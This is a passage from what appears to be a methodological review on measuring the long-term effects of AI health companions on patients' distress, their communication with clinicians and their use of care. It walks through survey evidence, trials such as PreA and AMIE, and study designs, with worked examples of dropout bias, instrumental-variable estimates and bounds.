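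Researchers can also use a test from drug safety, where doctors check whether a side effect fades when the patient stops the drug. If the evening summary seems to upset the man with diabetes, researchers could turn it off for two weeks and then, if he agrees, turn it back on. If his dread disappears and then returns, the summary is probably the cause, but if the dread doesn't change, something else is.

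### Detecting strain from illness or life

A companion might also detect strain that it didn't cause. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* describes early detection of distress as an advantage of mental health chatbots. A person with heart failure who writes every day could show signs of despair months before their next appointment. In a simple example, Pan told ChatGPT that his blood pressure was "finally" normal, and it picked up on the word and suggested that he was measuring to calm himself.

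The evidence supports this kind of detection only in part. When Quan and colleagues reduced the estimates to two categories, agreement beyond chance between the system and the participants was 0.54 for pleasant or unpleasant feelings and 0.15 for calm or agitated ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A companion could therefore often detect that someone felt bad, but would be poor at distinguishing weary sadness from panic, which may need different help.

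It is also hard to tell what caused the distress that a detector finds. A message such as "I can't stop thinking about my results" could come from someone with a frightening diagnosis or from someone whose companion misread harmless results. A developer that monitors its own product has a reason to blame the illness, so independent researchers should judge at least a sample of cases. Telling users that they seem distressed could also alarm them, especially if the detector is wrong two times in three. Before switching detection on, a study team therefore needs to decide who will see alerts and how they will respond.

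## Communication with clinicians

When a companion detects distress, the patient's doctor is often the person best placed to act, but may not know that the patient uses one. Long studies therefore need to track how patients and clinicians interact. Researchers can separately measure whether patients tell clinicians about their AI use, how prepared and active patients are in visits, whether their trust in the clinician changes, and whether the companion leads them to add, delay or replace visits.

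Different parts of a patient's communication with clinicians can change in opposite directions. In an invented example, a woman with asthma starts using a companion in January. It helps her record when she gets breathless, and at her February review she asks for an inhaler that is easier to use and gets one. She doesn't mention the companion because she doesn't want her doctor to feel checked up on. In April she has a lingering cough. The companion suggests acid reflux, her doctor says it is a cold, and a second doctor diagnoses reflux. In May she skips a routine review because the companion tells her that her readings look fine. In June she wheezes all night, the companion urges her to get help, and she sees a doctor the next morning.

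| | Six months before | First six months with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her doctor about AI use | Nothing to tell | No |
| Confidence in talking to doctors (5 to 25) | 14 | 20 |
| Trust in her own doctor (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Routine reviews | 2 | 1 |
| Other visits | 1 | 3 |

The companion would look successful in a study that measured only her confidence, and harmful in one that measured only trust. Her total visits rose from three to four, but she missed the review that might have prevented the bad night.

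### Whether patients tell their doctors

Many patients seem not to tell their physicians that they use AI. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, recruited mostly through Instagram. Of these, 519 had used AI before a medical visit. When asked whether they had told a physician, 428 of the 519 (82.5%) said no and 62 said yes. Among those who said no, 88% had feared a negative reaction, 73% had not wanted to undermine the physician's authority, and only 30% said the physician hadn't asked.

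The researchers did not establish that a visit took place after the AI use, so the result does not show that four in five patients hide AI use from their doctors. Of the 519, 144 said they had at some point given up a visit because of an AI answer, which would have left them with no doctor to tell. But "no" was just as common (82.7%) among people who had never given up a visit for this reason, so skipped visits probably explain little of the result. The sample was also much younger than the Polish population.

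Young Americans also often don't disclose their chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI use among psychiatric patients, describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody. Yet chatbot users had 1.89 times the odds of having discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months, so at least some of those who told nobody probably had a chance to tell a physician.

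In the United States, 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when using AI in their care, according to *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026).

Patients may overestimate how badly doctors will react to their use of AI. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms. Many hid this from their doctors and presented what they had learned as their own thoughts. Those who told their doctors generally described fuller explanations and better conversations. But patients with approachable doctors are probably more willing to speak up, so those who hid their AI use might not have been received as well.

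### Preparation and participation

The four-week diary study *More than Decision Support* gives the closest view of how patients use AI around visits. Its 25 participants, all in China and expecting several appointments that month, wrote 587 entries about consulting language models or clinicians. Of these, 478 covered only a language model, 29 only a clinician and 80 both. Eighteen participants said AI had helped them describe their symptoms accurately and clearly. One woman with gum disease brought three questions about her crown to her appointment, prompted by the model's suggestions.

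Another participant concluded from an AI's list of typical symptoms that she had a middle-ear infection. Her doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. She said yes, and he checked again and confirmed the infection. The list helped here, but the researchers warn that a model preparing a patient also shapes what the doctor hears. If it suggests the wrong illness, the patient may stress irrelevant symptoms and leave out important ones. A doctor who doesn't know the patient used AI can't allow for this.

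The participants were probably unusually keen. The study began with 42 people. Seven left, and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too short or off the subject. The remaining 25 had an average age of 25, and 21 were women. The researchers paid $1.50 for each entry describing a consultation and nothing for a day without one, which may have encouraged people to ask an AI something every day. They also collected only the patients' accounts.

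In Ding and Wang's interviews, one patient influenced their treatment after consulting an AI. They had a sudden toothache at night, and the AI mentioned irrigation, or rinsing out the infected area, as a possible alternative to extraction. The next day the dentist recommended extraction. The patient, who was afraid of it, asked whether they could try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

To see whether such experiences were common, Ding and Wang surveyed 546 people who had used AI for symptoms and had also seen a clinician in the past six months. They tested two *pathways*, meaning chains of associations in which one rating predicts a second and the second predicts a third. The pathway for participation started with how highly people rated the AI's explanations. Each extra point on this five-point scale went with 0.57 points more on a scale of how sensibly people felt they judged their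 symptoms. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.35 points more participation in the visit. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

$$0.57 \times 0.35 = 0.20$$

Judgement of symptoms accounts for about a third of the total association of 0.62 points, and the remaining 0.42 points were separate from it. Ding and Wang call this middle step "calibrated illness appraisal", but respondents rated their own judgement and nobody checked it against a diagnosis, so someone whom an AI had wrongly reassured could score highly.

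Other surveys suggest a more modest benefit. The Polish respondents rated how well AI had prepared them to talk to a physician at 3.19 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. In the West Health and Gallup poll, 46% said AI had made them more confident when asking questions or talking to a medical professional, according to Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*.

### Trust in the clinician

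Cancer patients in Türkiye used their doctors to check a chatbot. Ding and Wang's other pathway concerns trust in physicians when people do the reverse. People who rated the AI one point higher reported 0.69 points more agreement between the AI and their physicians, and 0.65 points more help from the AI in understanding what physicians told them. Each additional point of agreement was associated with 0.15 points more trust in physicians, and each additional point of help with understanding was associated with 0.20 points more. The indirect associations between the AI rating and trust in physicians were therefore 0.10 through agreement and 0.13 through understanding. A further 0.25 went through neither.

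The interviews suggest that understanding a doctor's reasoning could raise trust. Some participants had suspected doctors of prescribing unnecessary treatment, but became less suspicious after an AI explained the reasoning.

But the survey can't show that AI raised anyone's trust in their doctor. Respondents answered everything in one sitting, and the AI consultation and the doctor's visit did not have to concern the same illness. The six main ratings all correlated with one another, at 0.44 to 0.63, as we would expect if some people simply give generous answers. The models did not adjust for age, illness or anything else. People who already trust their doctors may also think well of an AI that agrees with them.

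The survey also didn't ask about disagreement between an AI and a clinician, which is where trust is most at risk. One interviewee had radiating pain that an AI suggested could be shingles. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. Another physician then confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the participant trusted the first physician less afterwards. The participant still relied on doctors to settle the matter, so trust in the profession apparently survived. Studies should measure trust in individual doctors and trust in the profession separately.

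Disagreement with physicians may be fairly common. Among the 880 Polish respondents who had used AI for health, 49.5% had afterwards questioned a physician's diagnosis or recommendations. Patients can question a physician's advice without distrusting the physician. One woman in the diary study asked an AI about a course of light and ozone therapy, decided to have one round instead of more, and discussed this with her doctor, who agreed that the plan was workable.

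### Visits added, delayed or replaced

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health don't then see a professional. In the KFF poll, 42% of those who used AI for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who used it for physical health advice followed up with a professional. About one in five adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, twice the share among older adults. In the Pew survey, 15% of all adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, but Kikuchi and colleagues did not report what those people decided.

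Someone who asks AI how much vitamin D is in salmon has no reason to see a doctor, so a lack of follow-up doesn't show that AI replaced a visit. When asked more directly, people reported effects in both directions. Of the 519 Polish respondents who had used AI before a visit, 52% had booked an appointment sooner after using AI and 28% had given one up because the AI suggested they didn't need it, though the same person could have done both. In the West Health and Gallup poll, 22% said AI had helped them spot a concern sooner and 14% said they had skipped a visit because of AI.

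Some of those visits might not have happened even without AI. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the same poll had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to pay for one. For someone who can't afford a doctor, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing.

Studies need to measure whether the right people see a doctor, as well as how many visits there are. Suppose 20 of 100 people with a new symptom need a doctor. The table compares what all 100 do without a companion and with each of two companions.

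| | No companion | Companion A | Companion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a doctor and went (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Didn't need a doctor but went (of 80) | 30 | 19 | 25 |
| Total visits | 44 | 36 | 36 |

Both companions reduce visits by eight. Companion A gets three more people to care they need, while companion B keeps three such people at home. A health system that counted only appointments would rate the two equally. To tell them apart, clinicians would have to judge afterwards who needed to be seen.

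### Do companions improve consultations or strain them?

The argument that AI improves care comes partly from patients. In *Generative AI as Third Agent*, Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), a group of patient advocates, computer scientists and physicians, argue that AI lets people understand their own records and bring information to doctors instead of only receiving it. When Hugo Campos's father developed a severe itchy rash, the first dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave several chatbots his father's records and photographs of the rash, and they suggested a link with kidney disease. After checking the suggestions online and by email with medical professionals, he changed his father's diet and skin care and applied a steroid cream. The rash improved greatly within ten days. Campos and colleagues see this as a more equal partnership between patient and clinician.

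One case can't show which part of the plan worked, or whether the rash would have faded without it. Campos was also an experienced user who could email professionals. He and his co-authors acknowledge that people without such skills may benefit less, and that AI could cause friction or undermine trust. But they note that doctors once worried about patients searching the internet, and that research has not shown such searches to harm health outcomes or the doctor-patient relationship.

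Kahlon and colleagues are more worried, particularly about psychiatry. They describe patients having a second consultation, with a chatbot, that the clinician knows nothing about. A chatbot that flatters may confirm a mistaken self-diagnosis, and the patient may then describe their symptoms to fit it. At worst, the clinician misses signs of danger. They cite a review of 26 apparent cases of psychosis that involved heavy chatbot use, in which the conversations may have been important evidence. They note that such case reports can't establish that chatbots caused the psychosis or how often it happens. Another risk, described in the diary study, is "misplaced calm", when a gentle explanation reassures someone who needs urgent care.

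Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 American Psychological Association survey of 1,200 psychologists, in which 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. In the same survey, 30% reported patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help. The true figures are probably higher, because psychologists can report only the patients they know about, and the figures don't measure whether AI helped or harmed those patients. Wójcik and colleagues report that health professionals in Poland say they have little guidance on how to respond when patients bring them information from AI.

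Both sides want patients and clinicians to discuss AI use openly. Kahlon and colleagues describe how clinicians can raise the subject by treating AI use as normal, asking what the patient finds useful before discussing risks, and inviting the patient to bring AI conversations to the next visit. The two sides mainly disagree about what happens when nobody raises it.

If companions displace care, people who have one should take longer to see a clinician about a serious new symptom than similar people who don't. If companions strain relationships with doctors, trust should fall after the AI and the doctor disagree and stay lower for months. If secrecy is the problem, patients whose companion sends the doctor a summary should do better than patients who have the same companion without that feature. Kahlon and colleagues cite a review of ten studies of AI in physician-patient communication. Two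 of the studies assessed trust, and none assessed it over the long term.

### Trials of AI before a visit

Randomised evidence so far supports optimism about AI's effect on communication with clinicians, but only for AI that the clinic provides. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centres. Before seeing a specialist, patients used a chatbot called PreA on their own, used it with staff help, or didn't use it. PreA asked about their medical history, suggested preliminary diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist.

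| Average | No PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Physicians' rating of care coordination | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Staff help made no difference to the results. Consultations were 76 seconds shorter with PreA, down from 265 seconds, which could be because doctors had less to ask or because patients had less chance to talk. Patients found communication easier with PreA, by about 0.7 standard deviations, so they don't seem to have felt rushed. The physicians' rating is harder to interpret, because they could see which patients came with a report and may have been rating the report.

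Google tested a similar system, AMIE, in a Boston primary care practice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues report that 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary, and found them useful for preparing. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

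The study had no control group. A physician watched every chat and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors. Patients rated the conversation only after speaking to the physician, so their ratings may partly reflect satisfaction with the physician. The researchers excluded mental health complaints, so the results don't apply to the psychiatric concerns.

Google has since announced a randomised study comparing its conversational AI with standard practice at Included Health, an American healthcare provider (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). A later Google Research post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes the study as ongoing.

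Evidence from consulting rooms is mostly about AI scribes, which listen to the conversation and draft the notes. Campos and colleagues say early reports suggest patients and clinicians feel more connected when the clinician can look away from the keyboard.

The clinician automatically receives PreA's report or AMIE's transcript, so patients don't have to disclose that they used the system. Most of the Polish respondents chose a tool themselves and didn't tell their clinicians about it. Patients in the PreA and AMIE studies were also preparing for a particular appointment, whereas a companion that someone consults for a year has many more chances to make a visit seem unnecessary.

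### Scales, recordings and records

Patients use the PEPPI (Perceived Efficacy in Patient–Physician Interactions) to rate their confidence in tasks such as explaining their main concern to a doctor and getting their questions answered. It has ten questions, or five in a short version that suits repeated surveys. Because it measures confidence, patients can answer it in months when they have no appointment. It doesn't measure whether they ask questions during appointments.

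CollaboRATE measures shared decision-making in a particular visit. In three questions, patients can rate from 0 to 9 how much effort the clinician made to help them understand their health issues, to listen to what matters most to them, and to include what matters most to them in choosing what to do next. Researchers often report the share of patients who give the top rating on all three questions. Patients should answer soon after each visit, because a monthly form would blend several visits.

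Researchers can measure trust with established scales of trust in physicians. Ding and Wang adapted five statements about competence, honesty and concern for the patient. Mark Hall and colleagues published separate short measures for trust in one's own physician and trust in the medical profession, and researchers could use these to tell the two apart in the shingles case.

Coders can use recordings of visits to count how often the patient asks a question, voices a concern or states a preference, and to note whether anyone mentions AI. The coders should not know which patients have a companion, and two of them should code a sample of the same recordings to check that they agree. Recording is expensive and intrusive, and people may behave better when they know they are being recorded, so a large study could record one planned visit per person near the start and another near the end.

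| Part | Patient's report | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the clinician about AI | A question about a specific recent visit | Recording, or a question to the clinician |
| Preparation and participation | PEPPI and CollaboRATE | Coded recording |
| Trust in the clinician | Trust scale | Changes of doctor and requests for second opinions, though both have other causes |
| Visits | Monthly question about appointments | Appointment, hospital and insurance records |

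### Why patients' reports are not enough

Patients forget visits, especially if they have many, and may not want to admit that they skipped one. They also can't report a delay they never noticed, such as a month spent mistaking a tumour's symptoms for indigestion. Response shift can affect their ratings too, since someone whose companion explains what a good consultation looks like may then give the same doctor lower CollaboRATE scores.

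In the Polish survey, researchers asked about using AI, telling a physician and skipping visits, but did not tie the answers to a single occasion. They collected no names, which may have made people more candid but left no way to check whether a visit took place. A long study could avoid both problems by asking about the most recent appointment and getting its date from the clinic.

To link questionnaire answers to medical records, researchers need each participant's permission to use named types of records from a stated period. They also need a way to match each person to the right records without storing names beside the answers. Brodeur and colleagues obtained written consent and a separate American health-privacy authorisation, then reviewed patients' charts eight weeks after the visit to find the final diagnosis. They could do this partly because all 100 were patients of the same practice.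 People in a year-long study may also use a walk-in clinic, a hospital in another city and an online doctor, so researchers would miss some visits unless they had insurance or regional records.

Researchers should request medical records for the control group as well, and the records should cover at least a year before the study. Without the earlier records, researchers couldn't tell that someone who now sees a doctor once a year used to go twice. Some participants will refuse, and those who hide their AI use from their doctor may be the most likely to do so. Researchers should therefore compare the questionnaire answers of people who agreed with those of people who didn't.

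Records show that an appointment took place but rarely why, and they omit visits that people considered but never booked. Researchers can look for the consequences of these missed visits, such as an emergency admission for a condition that a routine visit would usually catch. They can also ask all participants each month whether they had a symptom that worried them and what they did about it. If a participant reports a breast lump in March and has her first appointment in July, clinicians can judge whether the delay mattered, and her conversations with the companion may show whether it contributed to the delay.

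## Study designs that can show cause over months

Even a complete medical record can't show what a patient would have done without an AI companion. If a woman waits four months before a doctor examines her breast lump, her companion may have reassured her, or she may put off appointments anyway. Researchers can't observe the same four months both with and without the companion, so they compare her with other people or with herself at other times, and the comparison they choose determines what they can conclude.

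| Design | What researchers do | Question they can answer | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort with repeated surveys | Follow people who chose to use a companion | How do users change, and who leaves? | For claims about cause, that nothing unmeasured affects both use and outcome |
| Randomised trial with a withdrawal phase | Give a random group the companion, then switch it off | What does access do, and how much of the effect lasts? | Both groups lose similar people, and few controls find a substitute |
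| Randomised encouragement | Invite or remind a random half of people who all have access | What does use do to the people whom the encouragement persuaded? | Encouragement affects the outcome only through use |
| Micro-randomised trial | Vary single messages at random, many times per person | What does one message do in the next minutes or days? | Earlier messages don't distort the effect of later ones |

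### Following users without a control group

Cohort studies are good for describing ordinary use and finding rare problems. If a companion seriously distresses one user in a thousand, a trial with 200 companion users would probably include no such case, while a cohort of 200,000 would include about 200. Their weakness is that users chose the companion, often when their lives were changing for other reasons.

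Schäfer and colleagues, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, studied adults who used the mental health chatbot Clare. They recruited participants through online advertisements between November 2023 and April 2024 and surveyed them at sign-up, a few days after they started using Clare, and after four and eight weeks. Among those who answered at four weeks, life satisfaction had risen by 6.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35, nearly one standard deviation. Stress and social anxiety had fallen, while loneliness had risen slightly.

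These people had made an average of 3.3 calls to Clare and sent 24 messages. A gain that large after so little use is hard to attribute to a chatbot. Some of it is probably regression to the mean, because people often look for help when they feel unusually bad. Among the 21 people who remained at eight weeks, the gain in life satisfaction had shrunk from 5.4 points to 2.2. The researchers say they can't tell whether Clare caused the changes, because they had no control group and people did not drop out at random.

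Dropouts can make average stress appear to fall more than it did. The 53 people in the four-week sample had a mean stress score of 10.5 when they signed up, and the 21 people in the eight-week sample had a mean of 8.1 at the end. Comparing those two figures would give a fall of 2.3 points. But the 21 had started at 8.8, so their own stress fell by only 0.6 points. Nearly three quarters of the apparent fall came from more stressed people dropping out. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each person with their own earlier score.

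Dropout doesn't always make the product look better, though. Early ratings of the working alliance with Clare averaged 3.76 out of 5 in the full cohort, 3.20 among people who stayed in the data for four weeks, and 2.91 among those who stayed for eight. So the people who remained had, on average, started with a weaker bond than those who left. Men made up 46% of the people who signed up but 21% of the four-week sample. The samples are also small enough for errors to matter. The published table lists nobody from Germany at four weeks but three people at eight, although everyone in the eight-week sample should also be in the four-week one.

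### What Apple's study can show

Apple announced a far larger project, the Apple Health AI Usage Study, on 15 November 2026. Up to 200,000 people in the United States can join if they are at least 21 and have an iPhone 15 Pro or later. They ask health questions in a study app that uses technology from OpenEvidence, a company whose AI many clinicians use to look up medical research. The app's answers link to the published studies they draw on. Participants can also share data such as their resting heart rate, sleep and lab results.

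Apple wants to learn what makes people trust its AI health chatbot's answers, whether they understand them, and what they then do about their health. It will also study whether the app could help people prepare for doctors' appointments. ICT&health's *Apple and OpenEvidence study AI's role in personal health* (2026) notes that most assessments of medical AI focus on accuracy, although people can misunderstand an accurate answer. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) cites an Oxford study in which chatbots identified nearly 95% of conditions when researchers tested them on clinical cases, but ordinary people using them reached the right answer less than 35% of the time.

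Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) reports that the study will run for more than 12 months with monthly surveys, and AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) calls it a year-long project. Apple's announcement gives no duration or registration number and mentions no control group or random assignment, though a public announcement may leave out such details. If everyone gets the same app and researchers only observe what happens, the project is a very large cohort study.

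In a cohort of this kind, participants can rate the answers they receive, so researchers could see which kinds of answer people trust, whether ratings fall after a confusing reply, and whether trust changes between month 1 and month 10. If clinicians also marked a sample of the answers, researchers could check whether participants' trust in them matches their quality. Researchers would need to keep copies, because OpenEvidence deletes each question and answer within 24 hours, according to Technopolis News.

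It is harder to show that an app helps people prepare for appointments. Suppose 70% of people who use the app before an appointment feel well prepared, compared with 55% of people who don't. The app may have helped, or it may have attracted people who usually prepare well anyway. Comparing the same person's visits with and without the app would remove stable differences between people, but not differences between visits, since people probably prepare more for an appointment about a lump than for a flu jab.

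Enrolling 200,000 people reduces the sampling error on a percentage to about 0.2 points, but it doesn't make the sample representative. People who own a recent iPhone and volunteer for an Apple study probably trust Apple more than other Americans do. Many will also ask ChatGPT the same questions, and the study app won't record those conversations. Participants decide whether to share survey answers and health data, so the people who share both may be unusually trusting.

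Apple could cheaply answer several causal questions by randomising features inside the app. Apple wants to know whether using personal data makes answers more relevant and easier to understand. For people who have agreed to share their data, the app could use it to answer a random half of their questions. Comparing people who share their data with people who don't would reveal little about its effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. The app could also show citations to a random half of users.

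### Trials that switch the companion off

Random assignment at the start prevents enthusiasts from choosing the companion group themselves. It shows the effect of giving people access to a companion, so researchers should compare everyone they assigned to the companion with everyone they assigned to the control group, including people who never opened the app. Dropping the non-users would leave keen people in one group and a mixture of keen and reluctant people in the other.

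The question a trial can answer also depends on what the control group receives. A control group that receives nothing shows whether the companion is better than no companion, though its members may become discouraged when they learn they have missed out. The diabetes-prevention trial compared an app with human coaching, which is closer to the choice a health service faces. Giving the control group the same app without the conversation, as in *Bloom*, shows the effect of the conversation itself.

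A simple withdrawal phase, like the one in the exercise-partner trial, cannot separate the effect of removing the companion from the effect of novelty wearing off. If a lead of 1,000 steps a day shrinks to 300 after the companion is switched off, some or all of that 700-step drop might have happened even if it had stayed on.

Researchers can randomly assign people to no companion, a companion for six months, or a companion for all twelve months, and compare the three groups in the same month.

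| Group | Daily steps in month 12 |
|---|---|
| No companion | 6,000 |
| Companion for months 1 to 6 | 6,300 |
| Companion for months 1 to 12 | 6,900 |

In this invented example, the first six months with the companion left a lasting gain of 300 steps, and keeping it for another six months added 600 more. The weather can't explain these differences because all three groups were measured in the same month.

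Switching a companion off is only informative if people then go without one. Someone who loses a study companion can open ChatGPT the same evening, so researchers need to ask about use of other chatbots throughout the withdrawal phase. Some people may also have come to depend on the companion emotionally. Researchers should tell everyone the switch-off date when they join, let them keep their records, and offer human support to those who struggle.

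### Encouraging people who already have access

Researchers can't withhold a companion that anyone can download, but they can randomise who is encouraged to use it. In an *encouragement design*, everyone may use the companion, and a random half also get an invitation, a short lesson and regular reminders.

Suppose 30% of the people without encouragement use the companion and 50% of the people with it do. The encouragement has raised use by 20 percentage points. At the end of the study, average wellbeing is 0.03 standard deviations higher in the encouraged group. That is a tiny difference, but it is an average over everyone, and most people did the same thing whether or not they got reminders. Out of every 100 people:

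| Kind of person | Number | Did encouragement change their use? |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the companion anyway | 30 | No |
| Won't use it either way | 50 | No |
| Uses it only if encouraged | 20 | Yes |

If encouragement works only through use, all of the benefit must have gone to the 20 people whose use it changed. Dividing the difference in the outcome by the difference in use gives the effect on them:

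$$\frac{0.03}{0.50 - 0.30} = \frac{0.03}{0.20} = 0.15 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Economists call this an *instrumental variable* estimate. Random assignment justifies the 0.03 and the 0.20, but dividing one by the other also assumes that the reminders affect wellbeing only through use of the companion. A reminder that says "Have you thought about your health today?" might prompt some people to phone a friend or take a walk without opening the companion. If this alone raises average wellbeing by 0.01, only 0.02 came through use, and the true effect on persuaded users is 0.10 rather than 0.15. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such outside effect by five. A reminder that mentions only the app is less likely to cause this error than one that gives health advice.

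The calculation also assumes that reminders discourage nobody from using the companion, and it treats use as yes or no. If reminders lead the 30 people who would have used the companion anyway to use it twice as much, some of the benefit comes from their extra use, and 0.15 is too high for the 20. Even when every assumption holds, the answer applies to people whom a reminder can persuade. We can learn little from it about people who already talk to a chatbot every night, who may be at the greatest risk of dependence.

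Encouragement designs need many participants. A trial in which everyone follows their assignment needs about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If encouragement raises use by only 20 percentage points, the effect to detect shrinks to 0.03, which takes about 17,400 people per group, or 25 times as many. A study the size of Apple's could reach that number if 17% of its participants were still answering at the end. If only 6% were, as in the Clare study at eight weeks, it would fall well short.

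### Randomising one message at a time

A companion might send someone hundreds of messages over a year, and each one can be a small experiment. In a *micro-randomised trial*, the software repeatedly selects at random whether to send a message or which kind to send. Researchers then compare what people do after each option, so each person serves as their own comparison.

Predrag Klasnja and colleagues used repeated randomisation to test HeartSteps, a walking app, with about 40 adults over six weeks. At first, a suggestion to be active raised the number of steps people took in the next half hour by about two thirds. The effect shrank as the weeks passed, which a single six-week average from a conventional trial would not have shown.

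*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of writing a daily message about exercise. Each day for 28 days, participants reported their mood and stress and wrote a sentence or two about their situation. The app then chose one of the five methods at random, with equal probability. Two methods used fixed messages written by psychologists, and the other three used a language model to adapt the message to what the participant had written. Participants rated each message from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

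Participants found the language model's messages more helpful than the fixed ones. The version that could see earlier messages and ratings scored highest, at 3.89, though the differences among the three language-model versions were not significant. Two of the five methods used a *bandit*, an algorithm that learns which persuasion technique gets the best ratings and uses it more often. Adding a bandit to the language model brought no extra benefit. In interviews, participants valued messages that acknowledged what they had told the app. Fixed messages couldn't do that, so the comparison doesn't show whether the language model's messages were rated higher for their writing or for their use of personal information.

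The design is limited for studying change over months. Participants rated each message right after receiving it, so the ratings measure first impressions, not whether people exercised. Hofer and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about their motivation to exercise at the beginning and end. But everyone had received a mixture of all five kinds of message, so the researchers could not attribute a change over the month to any one kind. One message can also affect how people respond to the next, so a moving message on Monday may make Tuesday's seem flat.

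The bandit learned from all participants at once, so one person's rating on Monday could change the message another person got on Tuesday. This breaks the usual assumption that participants don't affect each other. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 completed the final questionnaire. Hofer and colleagues note that the people who stayed gave many bad ratings, so the study did not keep only satisfied users. The people who left may still have been less satisfied on average.

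### When strained users leave first

Dropout can distort the results of any of these designs. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion and it causes emotional strain in 200 of them. By month 6, 70% of the strained users and 20% of the others have left the study. Strained users then make up about 9% of the remaining participants (60 of 700), although the companion caused strain in 20% of the original group.

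| | Strained | Not strained | Total | Share strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Left by month 6 | 140 | 160 | 300 | 47% |
| Still answering | 60 | 640 | 700 | 8.6% |

A researcher who surveyed the remaining 700 users would report strain in 8.6% of them, less than half the true figure. A companion that caused more strain would lose users faster, which could make its results look better. As strained users quit, their share would fall from month to month, and a developer could mistake this for progress.

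The most direct remedy is to find the people who left. Researchers could phone a random 60 of the 300, and if all 60 answered, about 28 would report strain. Scaling that up to all 300 gives 140 strained leavers, and adding the 60 strained users who stayed gives the true total of 200. The method assumes that the people who answer are like those who don't. If only half of the strained leavers answered, and all of the others did, the estimate would be about 15%, which is much closer to the true 20% than 8.6% is. A small payment and a two-question text message would probably help, as would asking people when they join for permission to contact them after they quit.

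Researchers can also use what people reported before they left. In the table, strained users had a 30% chance of staying and other users had an 80% chance. If earlier surveys had recorded who was strained, each strained user who stayed could count as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 people, and each of the others as 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 60 strained users who stayed would then represent 200 people and the 640 others would represent 800, which gives a strain rate of 20%. This *weighting* works if departures depend only on what researchers recorded beforehand. It fails when someone is fine in the March survey, gets a terrifying answer in April and deletes the app that night.

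The mixed-effects models that Schäfer and colleagues ran as a check depend on a similar assumption. These models use every answer people gave, including answers from people who later left. Most results pointed in the same direction as the main analysis, but this is reassuring only if the people who left had not changed after their last survey.

*Joint models* are meant to account for strain that goes unmeasured after people quit. Researchers fit one equation for how each person's strain changes and another for their chance of quitting, and let the two depend on each other. If people whose strain is rising tend to quit sooner, researchers can infer from the model that those who quit were probably getting worse. This inference depends on an assumed link between strain and quitting, which researchers can't check against strain they didn't measure. They should therefore repeat the analysis with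 weaker and stronger links and report how much the result changes.

Researchers can also calculate *bounds*, which assume almost nothing about the people who left. If none of the 300 leavers were strained, the share would be 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them were, it would be 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. This wide range shows how much the precise-looking 8.6% depends on assumptions about the leavers.

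In a randomised trial, the economist David Lee's method gives narrower bounds on the companion's effect. Suppose the trial starts with 1,000 people in each group. The companion group keeps 700, of whom 60 report distress caused by health advice, and the control group keeps 800, of whom 80 do. The distress rates are 8.6% and 10%, so the companion appears to help. But the control group includes 100 people who would have left if they had been given the companion. Researchers can't tell which 100, so they recalculate the control group's rate without them for the two most extreme cases. If all 80 distressed people are among the 100, the rate falls to 0%. If none are, it rises to 11.4%. The companion might therefore reduce distress by about 3 percentage points or increase it by nearly 9. These bounds apply to people who would have stayed in either group, and they assume that the companion never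 persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

### Novelty, updates and other chatbots

Early results can mislead in either direction. New users may be unusually enthusiastic, or frustrated because they haven't yet learned what to ask. A longer study can show how their responses change but not why, because the season, an illness or a software update may also affect them. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of time spent with the companion by randomly assigning people different start dates. In September, people who started in March and people who started in August have the same weather and the same version of the companion, so a difference between the two groups points to time spent with it.

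Updates are a bigger problem for AI companions than for most treatments. A pill stays the same during a trial, but a company may replace a language model with one that is more accurate, more flattering or less willing to discuss medicines. The company behind Clare made small software changes during the study but kept the same language model. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it means a paper published in November 2026 describes a model that people used in early 2024.

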